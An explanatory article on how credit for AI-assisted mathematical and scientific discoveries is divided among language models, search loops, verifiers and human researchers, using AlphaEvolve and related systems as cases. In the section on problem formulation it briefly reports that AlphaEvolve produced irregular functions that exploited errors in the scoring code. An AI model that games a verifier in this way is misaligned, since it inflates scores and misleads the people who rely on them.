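# Dividing credit for AI discoveries between language models, search loops, verifiers and people

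## What an AI discovery system consists of and why credit for its results is disputed

In May 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The usual benchmark is 49, which follows from a method the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve is an AI discovery system. Such systems combine a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write prose and computer code, with software that tests what the model writes and then prompts it again. People choose the problem and prepare the test. When such a system produces something new, the discovery could be credited to the model, the software around it, the test, or the people.

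Published accounts of the 48-multiplication method credit its discovery differently. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement, credits "AlphaEvolve's procedure". Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in the technical paper behind the announcement, also titled *AlphaEvolve*, write that the system developed a search algorithm, which then found the method. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, credit "a pipeline of large language models orchestrated by an evolutionary coding agent". All three descriptions are accurate but incomplete, and they could give readers quite different ideas of what the language model did.

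### How the 48-multiplication method came about

A matrix is a table of numbers. The textbook way to multiply two 4×4 matrices computes 16 entries from four products each, which makes 64 multiplications. Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, by multiplying well-chosen sums of entries, such as (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), and then adding and subtracting the results. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

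Saving one more multiplication matters because a programmer can cut a large matrix into blocks and repeat the saving at every level. The number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices then grows like n^2.792 rather than n^2.807. Methods too unwieldy for practical use had already reached a lower exponent, about 2.37. In November 2026 OpenAI released a preprint, with a partial machine-checked proof, claiming that the best possible exponent is 9/4 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026).

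Searching for such a method is largely a numerical problem. A 48-multiplication method consists of 48 products, each with 16 weights for the entries of one matrix, 16 for the entries of the other, and 16 that determine where the product goes in the answer. That makes 2,304 numbers, which must satisfy 4,096 equations exactly. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a description of the problem and a standard program that starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error. The language models then proposed changes to this program. After 15 rounds of changes, it had, among other things, a different optimizer, a smaller starting scale, random noise to encourage exploration, and a penalty on weights far from integers or half-integers. The improved program, run from many random starting points, produced the 48 products. The testing code rounded the weights to the nearest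 integer or half-integer so that the final method would be exact.

The language models wrote edits to a program, other code selected among the edited programs, and the winning program did the numerical work, so no language model wrote down the 48 products. The researchers had put the problem in a form that a numerical program could work on, and had asked in the prompt for solutions close to whole numbers.

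People also improved the method afterwards. In its original form, it needs complex arithmetic even when the matrices contain only real numbers. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, pointed out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the method could take anywhere from 50 to 144 real multiplications on real matrices. Dumas and colleagues removed this drawback the same month by finding a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's method into an equivalent one with rational weights, still with 48 multiplications. They also note that another group had announced a similar complex-valued result earlier. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, then produced a variant with smaller rounding errors. The most usable version of the method is therefore partly the work of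 people who had no part in the original run.

### The parts of a discovery system

It helps to have fixed names for the parts. The table gives five, with what filled each role in the matrix experiment.

| Term | Meaning | In the 48-multiplication run |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | What people supply before the run: the problem, its formulation, the verifier, hints and starting code | The problem description, a standard numerical program, the scoring code, and a request for near-integer solutions |
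| Proposer | The part that generates candidate solutions, usually a language model | Two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which wrote edits to the program |
| Search loop | The program that calls the proposer repeatedly and decides which earlier candidates to build on | A controller and a database of programs with their scores |
| Verifier | Whatever accepts, rejects or scores a candidate | Code that ran each program from several random starts and recorded the fewest multiplications reached, and how often |
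| Scaffold | Everything automatic around the model at run time | The search loop and the verifier, plus the code that built prompts and applied edits |

These categories overlap, which makes the verifier hard to classify. A person usually writes it, so it is part of the set-up, but it works automatically once the run starts, so it is also part of the scaffold. Someone who credits "the scaffold" for a result may therefore be partly crediting a person's decision about what to measure.

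Verifiers also come in several kinds, and a single project can use a scoring program, a proof checker and human mathematicians. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One was to construct small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve produced constructions, and a scoring program measured their size. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote proofs of formulas for the sizes. AlphaProof, a system that writes mathematical proofs in the language Lean, turned one of these proofs into a form that a computer could check step by step. The proofs for the four-dimensional sets were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand.

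A language model can fill this role too. AlphaEvolve has an option in which separate model calls grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as the simplicity of a program. Language models then act as both proposer and judge, and an account of credit has to treat these two contributions separately.

### One cycle of an evolutionary program search

AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search loop keeps a population of programs, makes altered copies of the better ones, and builds on the copies that score well. Packing circles into a square is a good example because the check is easy to understand.

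The task is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate is a list of centres and radii, 78 numbers in all. A short program can verify its score without any information about how the packing was found. The program checks that every circle lies inside the square and that, for each of the 325 pairs of circles, the distance between the centres is at least the sum of the two radii. If the candidate meets these conditions, its score is the sum of the radii; otherwise it is invalid.

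Before the run, a person supplies this checker and a starting program, which can be very crude, for instance one that places equal circles on a grid. Each cycle then goes as follows:

1. The search loop draws a parent program from its database, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration. It has to strike a balance here. Building only on the best program tends to leave the search stuck, so the database also preserves variety.
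2. The loop builds a prompt. This contains the parent's code, the earlier programs with their scores, instructions on how to write changes, and any background that the user has added, such as equations or research papers.
3. The language model replies with an edit, in the form of passages of code to find and new passages to put in their place. It might replace the grid with a hexagonal arrangement, or add a routine that pushes circles apart and lets them grow.
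4. The loop applies the edit, which gives a child program. The verifier runs the child, checks the packing that comes out and computes its score.
5. The child goes into the database with its score, where a later cycle may use it as a parent. The loop returns to the beginning.

With this procedure AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum for 26 circles from 2.634 to 2.635, and for 32 circles from 2.936 to 2.937.

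Most cycles contribute nothing directly to the best program. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 cycles each, using four similar systems on 16 tasks, including circle packing. On the mathematical tasks, the chain of parents from the best program back to the starting program was typically only six steps long. Most of the other cycles led to dead ends, although a failed branch can still have helped if its code appeared in a later prompt as inspiration.

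The program being evolved can be a search routine instead of one that builds a packing directly. The routine receives the best packing so far and a fixed amount of time, say 100 seconds, to improve it. Georgiev and colleagues used this "search mode" as their standard way to look for good constructions. They explain that a call to a language model is slow and expensive, whereas testing another candidate often takes almost no time or money, so they have the model write a routine that can try millions of candidates by itself. The system then runs two searches, one inside the other, and only the outer one calls the language model.

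The basic loop dates from 2023, when Google DeepMind introduced an earlier system, FunSearch. Its language model usually rewrote a single function inside a program skeleton that people had written (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, 2023). To look for cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line, the researchers wrote a routine that adds points one at a time, and the model supplied only the function that ranks the points. The result was a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known in eight dimensions.

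AlphaEvolve can rewrite a whole program of hundreds of lines, and it needs only thousands of samples from the language model, where FunSearch used around a million. Davis, who is sceptical of much else about AlphaEvolve, calls this drop remarkable and would like to see a proper explanation. It may mean that each proposal is now more useful, which would support giving the model more credit. But the prompts also became much richer, and the time allowed for testing each candidate rose from at most 20 minutes on a single processor to hours on many. Because of the longer testing, total computation did not fall by as much as the number of samples.

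### Two questions about credit

People arguing about these results often conflate two questions. The first is which part of the system made the difference between getting the result and not getting it. The second is whether the result shows that the model generalizes beyond its training data. Generalizing here means handling an out-of-distribution problem, one so unlike the training data that remembered or lightly edited examples would not cover it.

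Whether a result depended on the model is a separate question from whether the model generalized. Suppose the decisive edit in a packing run was an optimization routine that the model had memorized from an old textbook. The run might well have failed without the model, which would then deserve a good deal of causal credit, even though it had only recalled the routine. Now suppose the model came up with an unfamiliar idea, but random changes to the program would have reached the same score a day later. The idea would be evidence of generalization even though the result did not depend on it.

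Different questions about credit also require different evidence. To find out what caused a result, experimenters can run an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part of the system and measure the change. Novikov and colleagues ran several on AlphaEvolve, and the results were worse each time. But experimenters cannot tell from an ablation whether a useful edit was new to the model. That requires some idea of what the training data contained and how far the model's contribution departs from it.

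A result can be new without the model's contribution being new. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known result on an established problem clearly indicates a new discovery rather than one retrieved from the training data. This is a good argument about the final object, such as the cap set of 512 points, but it applies less directly to the edits that led there. In the matrix experiment, several of the edits (weight decay, noise in the gradients, penalties that change over the course of a run) are familiar machine learning techniques. Their combination may still have been new, but reaching 48 products is not enough to show whether it was.

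A high score is also not enough to identify its cause. Pelleriti and colleagues list several possible causes. The system may have found a new algorithmic structure, retuned the numbers in an existing program, or recombined ideas already present in the model. It may also have overfitted to the evaluator, which raises the score without a matching gain on the real task.

There are two broad views of these systems, and each tends to answer both questions at once. One is that the language model deserves most of the credit. Older evolutionary methods depended on handwritten rules for altering programs, which were hard to design and often missed what mattered in a given field. A language model replaces those rules with a broad knowledge of code and mathematics. Supporters of this view can point out that little else is specific to the problem. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a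 few hours to prepare a problem, and the original AlphaEvolve experiments on open mathematical problems started from simple or random constructions. Supporters can also note that Novikov and colleagues consider the 15 rounds of changes behind the 48-multiplication method highly non-trivial. They argue that new ideas must come from the model, because a database and a scoring program do not write new code, and that a result that beats decades of human effort is evidence that models can go beyond what they were trained on.

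On the opposing view, the model is one component of an engineered search, supplying plausible variations for the other parts to select from. Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a way of using test-time compute, meaning computation spent on a problem after training, to get far more out of a model than it would otherwise give. People also matter a great deal on this view. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, subject experts put in many months of effort to find the goals and constraints that would guide the system to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the user was an expert in the problem. They also judge that it excels at results already within reach of current mathematics, which had gone undiscovered because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so much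 time. A sceptic can accept every such result and still conclude that it demonstrates the power of patient trial and error with a reliable check. Davis also objects that, as of June 2025, Google DeepMind had not published how much human time the results took, how many attempts with different settings the team had made, or how much computation it had used, for either the successes or the failures.

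## Choosing a measure of credit

People who disagree about how much credit a model deserves are sometimes measuring credit in different ways. In a removal test, you take a part out and see whether the result disappears. In a replacement test, you swap the part for a simpler substitute and see how far performance falls. You can also estimate how much of the information in the answer each part supplied.

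In an invented example, a team runs a discovery system many times on the same problem and counts how often it succeeds.

| Configuration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 10% |
| Search loop with a proposer that makes random changes | 0% |
| Model and search loop together | 60% |

### Removal tests

Removing the search loop cuts success from 60% to 10%, a loss of 50 percentage points. Removing the model cuts it to 0%, a loss of 60 points. The two losses add up to 110 points, even though the full system's success rate is only 60%, because the sum counts 50 points twice. The system gains those 50 points only when the model and the search loop work together, so removing either one loses them.

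A published account that includes only one of these tests can therefore mislead readers even if everything in it is true. Readers may credit the search loop with five-sixths of the success if they learn only that success drops to 10% without it, or credit the model with all of the success if they learn only that nothing works without the model.

Removal tests can also give too little credit. Suppose a person puts a useful idea in the prompt, and the model would have thought of it anyway. Taking the idea out of the prompt changes nothing, and neither does keeping it there and swapping in a model that would not have thought of it. The tests therefore give neither the person nor the model credit for the idea, even though the system needed at least one of them to supply it.

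*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) requires, among other conditions for giving an AI system substantive scientific credit, that the system contributed in a way "without which the discovery would probably not have occurred". This removal test is hard to apply because estimating the probability takes many runs, and a discovery happens only once. Experimenters can compare a system's scores with and without a part, but scores can be a poor guide to discoveries. In AlphaEvolve's matrix experiment, a run that stopped at 49 multiplications would have scored almost as well as one that reached 48, but it would not have made a discovery.

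### Replacement tests

Some parts have to be replaced rather than removed, because the system cannot run without them. A search loop with no proposer has no candidates to test, so the invented example replaces the model with random changes. The size of the loss then depends on the substitute. If a small model in the same search loop succeeded 45% of the time, using it in place of the original model would lower the success rate by 15 points, compared with 60 for random changes. Each figure measures the original model's value relative to one substitute, so a replacement result means little unless the experimenter names the substitute.

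A good substitute also matches the original in everything except the property under test. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested whether written plans help language-model agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools). Adding a plan also lengthens the prompt, which alone might change the result, so they compared each plan with the same number of shuffled words from the company policy the agent had to follow. Across 265 matched comparisons on customer-service tasks, the real plans raised success by 7.17 points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The content of the plans therefore seems to have helped, though the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

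The replacement test can also apply to people, with current AI tools as the substitute. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes judging the human contribution to a paper by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did that work by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem or a decisive reformulation. A drawback is that the same human work will earn less credit as the tools improve, although the person's part in the discovery has not changed.

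### Dividing credit when parts need each other

Removal and replacement tests measure losses, which may not add up to the total gain. Dividing that gain into shares that do add up requires a rule. The best-known is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a group of players. It credits each part with the gain from adding it, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added one at a time.

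The invented system has two possible orders (with random changes and no search loop, assume it never succeeds):

- If the model comes first, it brings 10 points, and the search loop then adds 50.
- If the search loop comes first, it brings nothing, and the model then adds 60.

The model's average is (10 + 60) / 2 = 35 points. The search loop's is (50 + 0) / 2 = 25. The two averages add up to 60.

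For a system with n parts, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

v(S) is the performance of the system when it has only the parts in the set S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before part i, and the second is the gain from adding i to S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

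The same figures result from giving the model the 10 points it earns alone and splitting the 50 joint points evenly. The even split comes from one of the rule's axioms, which gives equal shares to parts that contribute interchangeably. That axiom is a convention about fairness, so no experiment could show that half of the joint gain belongs to the model. The 35 and 25 follow from that convention and the measured values of 10, 0 and 60.

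The shares also depend on how finely the system is divided. The example treats the search loop and its verifier as one part. If they count as separate parts, and the 50 joint points need all three parts, each part gets a third of those points. The model's share then falls from 35 points to about 27, and the search loop and the verifier get about 17 each, although the system and its success rate haven't changed.

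Researchers have begun to calculate Shapley values for language-model agents. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with all 32 combinations of five components that developers often add to a model: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On 100 school mathematics problems, the Shapley values were +0.194 for tool use, +0.065 for reflection, +0.023 for structured reasoning, +0.015 for memory and −0.057 for planning. These add up to 0.24, the fraction of problems the agent solved with all five components.

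The negative value means planning made the agent worse on average. An agent with only tool use, structured reasoning and reflection solved 43% of the problems, compared with 24% for the full agent. The values also changed with the task and the model. Reflection's value was almost zero (+0.004) on a set of questions that require combining several facts. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, the configurations Liu tried on the same questions all scored nearly the same, so there was hardly any gain to divide. These values divide credit only within the scaffold, since the model stayed fixed in each set of comparisons.

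Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, provide a real case in which parts depend heavily on each other. They studied agents that search Wikipedia to answer questions, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They divided each agent's work into four roles. For every combination of roles, they had the trained model perform those roles and the untrained model perform the rest. Training raised the accuracy of one agent, based on Llama-3.2-3B, by 31.6 points on one set of questions. The table shows three ways of crediting the roles for this gain. Each role's removal figure is the sum of all the published interaction terms that involve it.

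| Role taken over by the trained model | Gain when added alone | Loss when removed from the fully trained agent | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.1 | 25.7 | 10.3 |
| Deciding whether to search or answer | −2.5 | 19.4 | 5.8 |
| Writing the search query | 2.4 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Giving the final answer | 7.0 | 17.8 | 10.8 |
| Sum | 7.0 | 74.3 | 31.7 |

Trained reasoning adds almost nothing by itself, but removing it would eliminate most of the gain. Its Shapley value of 10.3 lies between these two effects but doesn't show how far apart they are. (The Shapley values add up to 31.7 instead of 31.6 because of rounding.) Another agent in the study, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, had the opposite pattern. Its trained roles overlapped, so their individual gains added up to 34.6 points, although training had raised accuracy by only 19.5. Chandradevan and colleagues therefore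 recommend reading Shapley values alongside the interaction terms.

Shapley values also share the main weakness of replacement tests, because they depend on what replaces each missing part. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a weak default model as the replacement in each of four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. On theorem-proving tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all four raised success from 5% to 85%, and the action module was credited with 66 of the 80 percentage points gained. When they repeated a robot cooperation task with another default model, the values changed. The ranking of the tested models was more stable, at least for reasoning, where about 92% of pairs kept their order. For reflection, only 58% did, which is not much better than chance.

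An experimenter can also leave the joint gain undivided. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, separates variation in scores into effects of the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and chance differences between runs. But its headline figure for the scaffold's share includes the interaction. The interaction could equally be assigned to the model, so it helps to check what any such percentage includes.

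### Gowers's hint measure

Success rates don't measure what a part contributed to the content of an answer, so a measure of information is more useful for that purpose. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed one in May 2026, in his section of *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues. The paper responds to an OpenAI model's solution of a famous geometry problem. Gowers suggests rating the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could rebuild it. The idea came out of discussions in his research group on automatic theorem proving, and he calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In Gowers's version an expert takes the place of the computer, so anything experts already know adds nothing to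 the measured difficulty.

Hints have a length in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. To make short hints possible, Gowers imagines a "hint book" that gives the most useful general hints the shortest codes. For the geometry problem, his first hint is to look for a counterexample, which might take one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. The second is to generalize the best known construction. Gowers asked the mathematician Will Sawin for a third, which was more technical and probably still not enough to make the rest routine. Gowers's impression is that the full series would still be fairly short.

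He raises several objections to the proposal himself. Length alone cannot be the right measure, because an expert can always do without a k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possible hints. He therefore suggests the measure 2^k + t, where t is the time the expert needs to rebuild the proof with the hint. Suppose a 5-bit hint leaves 10,000 steps of work, while a 13-bit hint leaves 1,000. The totals are 32 + 10,000 = 10,032 and 8,192 + 1,000 = 9,192, so the longer hint has a slightly lower total.

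Gowers points out that this formula is still too generous because it ignores the time a searcher who does not know the right hint spends on the wrong ones. He says that one can adjust for this but does not give a formula. One way to do so is to use an older measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) applies this measure to proofs. In terms of hints, it is equivalent to multiplying 2^k by t, as if the searcher spent the full time on every possible hint. The value is now 320,000 for the 5-bit hint and about 8.2 million for the 13-bit hint, so by this measure the shorter hint takes far less work.

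Another objection is that a short hint can be very surprising. Gowers had thought a little about the geometry problem, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. He argues that the one-bit hint should therefore count for more than one bit. Information theory has a standard way to do this. If experts gave the conjecture a 1 in 16 chance of being false, learning that it was false would count for four bits. The measure is also hard to apply, because experts differ in motivation, they may need fewer hints if they have more time, and it is not clear when the remaining work becomes an exercise. Gowers suspects that an earlier human proof would need longer hints, but he calls this comparison wild speculation.

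Hindsight is another problem. In an August 2026 blog post, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers reports that experts are often amazed by an AI solution at first, then decide that a suitable person could have found the approach "with the right small hint". That may well be true, but the hint looks small because they already know it. Someone who doesn't know a 10-bit hint has to find it among 1,024 possibilities.

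Nobody has compiled a hint book, so for now the measure is mostly a way to organize expert judgment. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) proposes a similar but more mechanical measure for machine-generated proofs, which compares the complexity of each step with the shortest reconstruction that a limited search can find from known results and earlier steps. Using a search instead of an expert makes the ratings repeatable, but they then depend on the search's limits.

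### Where the hints come from

Gowers's measure rates a whole proof. To divide credit with it, one also has to ask where each hint came from. Suppose a solution depends on choosing the right one of 1,024 equally likely approaches, a 10-bit hint. The hint could reach the system in several ways:

- A person names the approach in the prompt and so supplies all 10 bits.
- The search loop tries approaches at random until the verifier recognizes a success. No one gives the hint, and the system pays for it with hundreds of attempts.
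- The model proposes the right approach one time in four. It has narrowed 1,024 possibilities down to the equivalent of four, which is worth 8 bits, and repeated attempts with a verifier supply the other 2.

The matrix experiment combined the models' edits, selection among those edits, and hints from people. The hints included the numerical formulation, which the blog post *AI discovers "X"* presents as evidence that the human role was central. The 2,304 numbers in the final method add almost nothing to the hints and count as working time, because anyone with the improved program could compute them again.

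Tracing hints in this way requires good records. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends keeping the prompts, intermediate hypotheses, model outputs and human interventions. Without these records, it may be impossible to distinguish a machine's discovery from a human one that an AI system has reworded. Even with full records, counting bits does not show whether an idea was new, because a remembered technique can supply as many bits as an original one.

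The right measure depends on the question. A removal test is enough to show whether a part was necessary, provided that nothing else in the system could do the same job. Someone deciding whether an expensive model is worth its price needs a replacement test, with the cheaper model they would otherwise use as the substitute. Shapley values are useful when credit must be divided into shares of a total, as long as the interactions are reported beside them. Gowers's measure is the right one for determining who or what supplied the ideas. It is also the best starting point for judging whether a model generalized, because it identifies which ideas to compare with the training data.

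## Listing what people supplied before and during the run

Before measuring what the model or the search loop contributed, it helps to list everything people did. The list should include what they did after the run started, because researchers often look at a disappointing result, change the prompt and try again. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) recommends evaluating the whole workflow behind a mathematical claim, including the exact problem statement, the tools and the human interventions. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not where the ideas came from.

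Six questions cover most of what people supply. The examples are from the study in which Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems.

1. Who chose the problem? The researchers took the problems from the mathematical literature, some of them at the suggestion of colleagues. A literature search tool based on Google's Gemini 2.5 model suggested one, so even this step is not always purely human.
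2. Who formulated it? When a problem was about functions, the researchers usually restricted the search to a simpler family, such as functions with a fixed number of steps, so that a candidate became a list of numbers.
3. Who wrote the verifier? For one problem about routing traffic around a ring network, a colleague who was not an author of the study supplied the scoring code.
4. Who gave hints or starting code? A hint can be anything from a remark that a better answer exists to a complete program.
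5. Who steered the system midway? In one problem, the aim was to overlap a set of thin triangles so that together they cover as little area as possible. AlphaEvolve's first general programs did badly when there were many triangles, so the researchers told it to avoid that kind of arrangement. That was not enough, and they suggested a known construction as a starting point. The next programs did badly just above powers of two, and the researchers asked AlphaEvolve to fix that as well.
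6. Who repaired or interpreted the output? AlphaEvolve found record packings of 11 and 12 hexagons inside a larger hexagon. Johann Schellhorn then refined them, and pointed out that AlphaEvolve had not made its final construction completely symmetric.

The study partly meets Davis's request for information about failures and human time. It covers every problem the researchers tried, including those they tried only briefly. It gives only a typical preparation time, not the hours people spent on each problem.

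### How hints changed the results

The clearest example of a decisive hint comes from the problem of difference bases. A difference base is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference base for n = 6, because 1 = 1 − 0, 2 = 6 − 4, 3 = 4 − 1, 4 = 4 − 0, 5 = 6 − 1 and 6 = 6 − 0. The goal is to reach a large n with few numbers, so mathematicians compare sets by the square of their size divided by n. For {0, 1, 4, 6}, this ratio is 16/6, or about 2.667. The best set known before the study had 128 numbers and reached n = 6,166, for a ratio of 2.6571.

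AlphaEvolve could not beat that ratio without expert advice. It lowered the ratio to 2.6390 after the researchers showed it code for generating Singer difference sets, a classical algebraic construction. This hint contained a large part of the answer, because Singer sets already solve a closely related problem, in which every nonzero remainder after division by some number must occur exactly once as a difference. For example, the set {0, 1, 3} does this for division by 7. AlphaEvolve still had to turn such sets into a good difference base for ordinary whole numbers. Georgiev and colleagues did not give the same code to a conventional search program, so it is not clear how much of this remaining work needed a language model.

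A hint can also help without containing any method. In a plane with finitely many points, a Nikodym set is a set such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. In planes with q² points, where q is the square of a prime number, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then ran the experiment again and told AlphaEvolve that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the target. Sets this small were already in the literature, so the hint may have helped the models recall a published construction, or it may only have kept the search from stopping at a worse one.

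In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for any spacing d, the running sum over positions d, 2d, 3d and so on never goes above 2 or below −2. It reached length 200 before its progress slowed. When advised to try sequences in which the value at a product of two positions is roughly the product of the values at those positions, it reached 380 in the same amount of time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

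The hints people supply can come from earlier machine work. One problem is to place as many points as possible on a 64×64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. An earlier AI-assisted search had found 110 points, and the researchers who ran it guessed that 112 was possible but could not find an example in many months of trying. Georgiev and colleagues studied the earlier computer-generated constructions and advised AlphaEvolve to look for nearly symmetric arrangements, slightly off centre, with most points near the edge. It found a 112-point arrangement after a few days.

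The usefulness of hints varied even between two similar problems, both of which compare how many distinct sums and distinct differences a set of whole numbers can have. Without hints, AlphaEvolve raised the best lower bound in one problem from about 1.0598 to 1.1219, but in the other it reached only about 1.21, short of the known 1.2715. The study describes most of these comparisons as single experiments, so chance may account for part of the differences in results.

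### How the formulation changed the results

The way people formulate a problem can help the search without revealing anything about the answer. One of the 67 problems asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can be arranged so that each touches all the others. The obvious score, the number of touching pairs, gives a near miss no more credit than a pair that is far apart, so it doesn't show when the search is getting closer.

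The researchers used a smoother score. Two such cylinders touch exactly when the lines through their centres are a distance of 2 apart, so the error of an arrangement can be written as

E = Σ (2 − dᵢⱼ)²,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centre lines of cylinders i and j, and the sum covers every pair. E is zero only if all the cylinders touch, and every small improvement lowers it. Georgiev and colleagues found that scoring by distance made the search faster and more successful, though they give no figures for the comparison.

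With seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reduced the error to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. Other researchers had already proved that seven is possible, using about four months of processor time for one solution and one month for another. The tasks differed, because AlphaEvolve's arrangement is an extremely good approximation and someone would still have to prove that an exact solution lies nearby. With eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003. This may be because an arrangement of n cylinders has 4n − 6 free quantities and must meet n(n − 1)/2 conditions. Seven cylinders have 22 free quantities and 21 conditions, but for eight the conditions outnumber the free quantities, 28 to 26.

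The researchers also became better at formulating problems as the project went on. On their first problem, they asked AlphaEvolve directly for a mathematical function of any kind. The results were poor, partly because AlphaEvolve found irregular functions that exploited errors in the scoring code. The researchers attributed the poor results to their own inexperience. They would now ask it to write a program that searches only step functions, an approach that improved the previous bounds on several related problems. Someone comparing early and late results could easily credit the system with progress that came from its users.

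### What people did with the output

People's work after a run can change the result. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built promising Nikodym sets from complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The researchers replaced these by hand with simpler surfaces, added ideas from probability, and got a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best known. The record is therefore a human construction, but the researchers say AlphaEvolve's attempt gave them a great starting point.

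In another case, AlphaEvolve's output led the researchers to correct their own mistake. They believed they knew exactly which values of two constants made an inequality about polynomials true, and ran AlphaEvolve to confirm it. The results indicated that the inequality held for slightly more values than they had thought. When they inspected the polynomials AlphaEvolve had used, they realized they had overlooked a consequence of the problem's condition that the roots add up to zero. They then conjectured two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

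### Problem 57 on Ben Green's list

The mathematician Ben Green keeps a well-known list of 100 open problems. Problem 57 asks whether two families of functions, defined on a type of algebraic structure called an abelian group, are really the same. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe how a Google DeepMind agent helped to show that they are not. The agent combines a language model that writes proofs in Lean with AlphaProof and an evolutionary search loop. The work went back and forth between people and the agent:

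| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Posed the problem | Green |
| Solved a version in which the functions take real values | The agent |
| Explained that the functions were meant to take complex values | Green |
| Tried to prove the intended version | The agent, without immediate success |
| Found a candidate counterexample by approximate numerical calculation | Not stated |
| Wrote a formal statement that the candidate disproves the conjecture | The researchers |
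| Proved that statement | The agent |

The candidate was a group with only three elements and a separating functional, which is a linear test that distinguishes the two families. By Gowers's measure, this was probably the most valuable hint in the process, because it gave the answer (the families differ), the place to look and the test to use. Yet it is the only step between Green's clarification and the final proof that nobody can attribute to anyone from the published account. Most of the credit for the idea belongs to a researcher if one designed the numerical search, but the case for crediting AI is much stronger if a language model designed it.

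Tsoukalas and colleagues write that the agent autonomously solved the real-valued version and later autonomously proved the final statement. Both claims can be true even though the agent did not solve problem 57 autonomously.

People also did important work on results with a stronger claim to autonomy. The same agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It started from statements already written in Lean, much as AlphaProof had started from olympiad problems that experts had translated into Lean. After each success, experts checked that the Lean statement matched the original question. In problem 125, the word "density" was ambiguous. The agent found a proof for one reading, then also solved the problem after the wording was corrected to "lower density".

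Researchers sometimes deliberately leave the system more to discover. In a problem about how fast an optimization method converges, they let the agent change the method's step-size schedule. The agent found a new schedule, along with a proof that the method converges faster than earlier work had shown.

### A hypothesis about bacterial genes

In biology, people often supply most of the evidence as well as the question. Google's AI co-scientist is a system in which several agents based on Gemini models propose, criticize and rank research hypotheses. In early 2025, José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, tested whether it could explain how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces of DNA build their own protein shells, but they need tails from viruses called phages to get into new cells. In experiments they had not yet published,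 the researchers had already shown that this DNA can use tails from many different phages, which lets it reach new species. After about two days, the system ranked the same explanation first.

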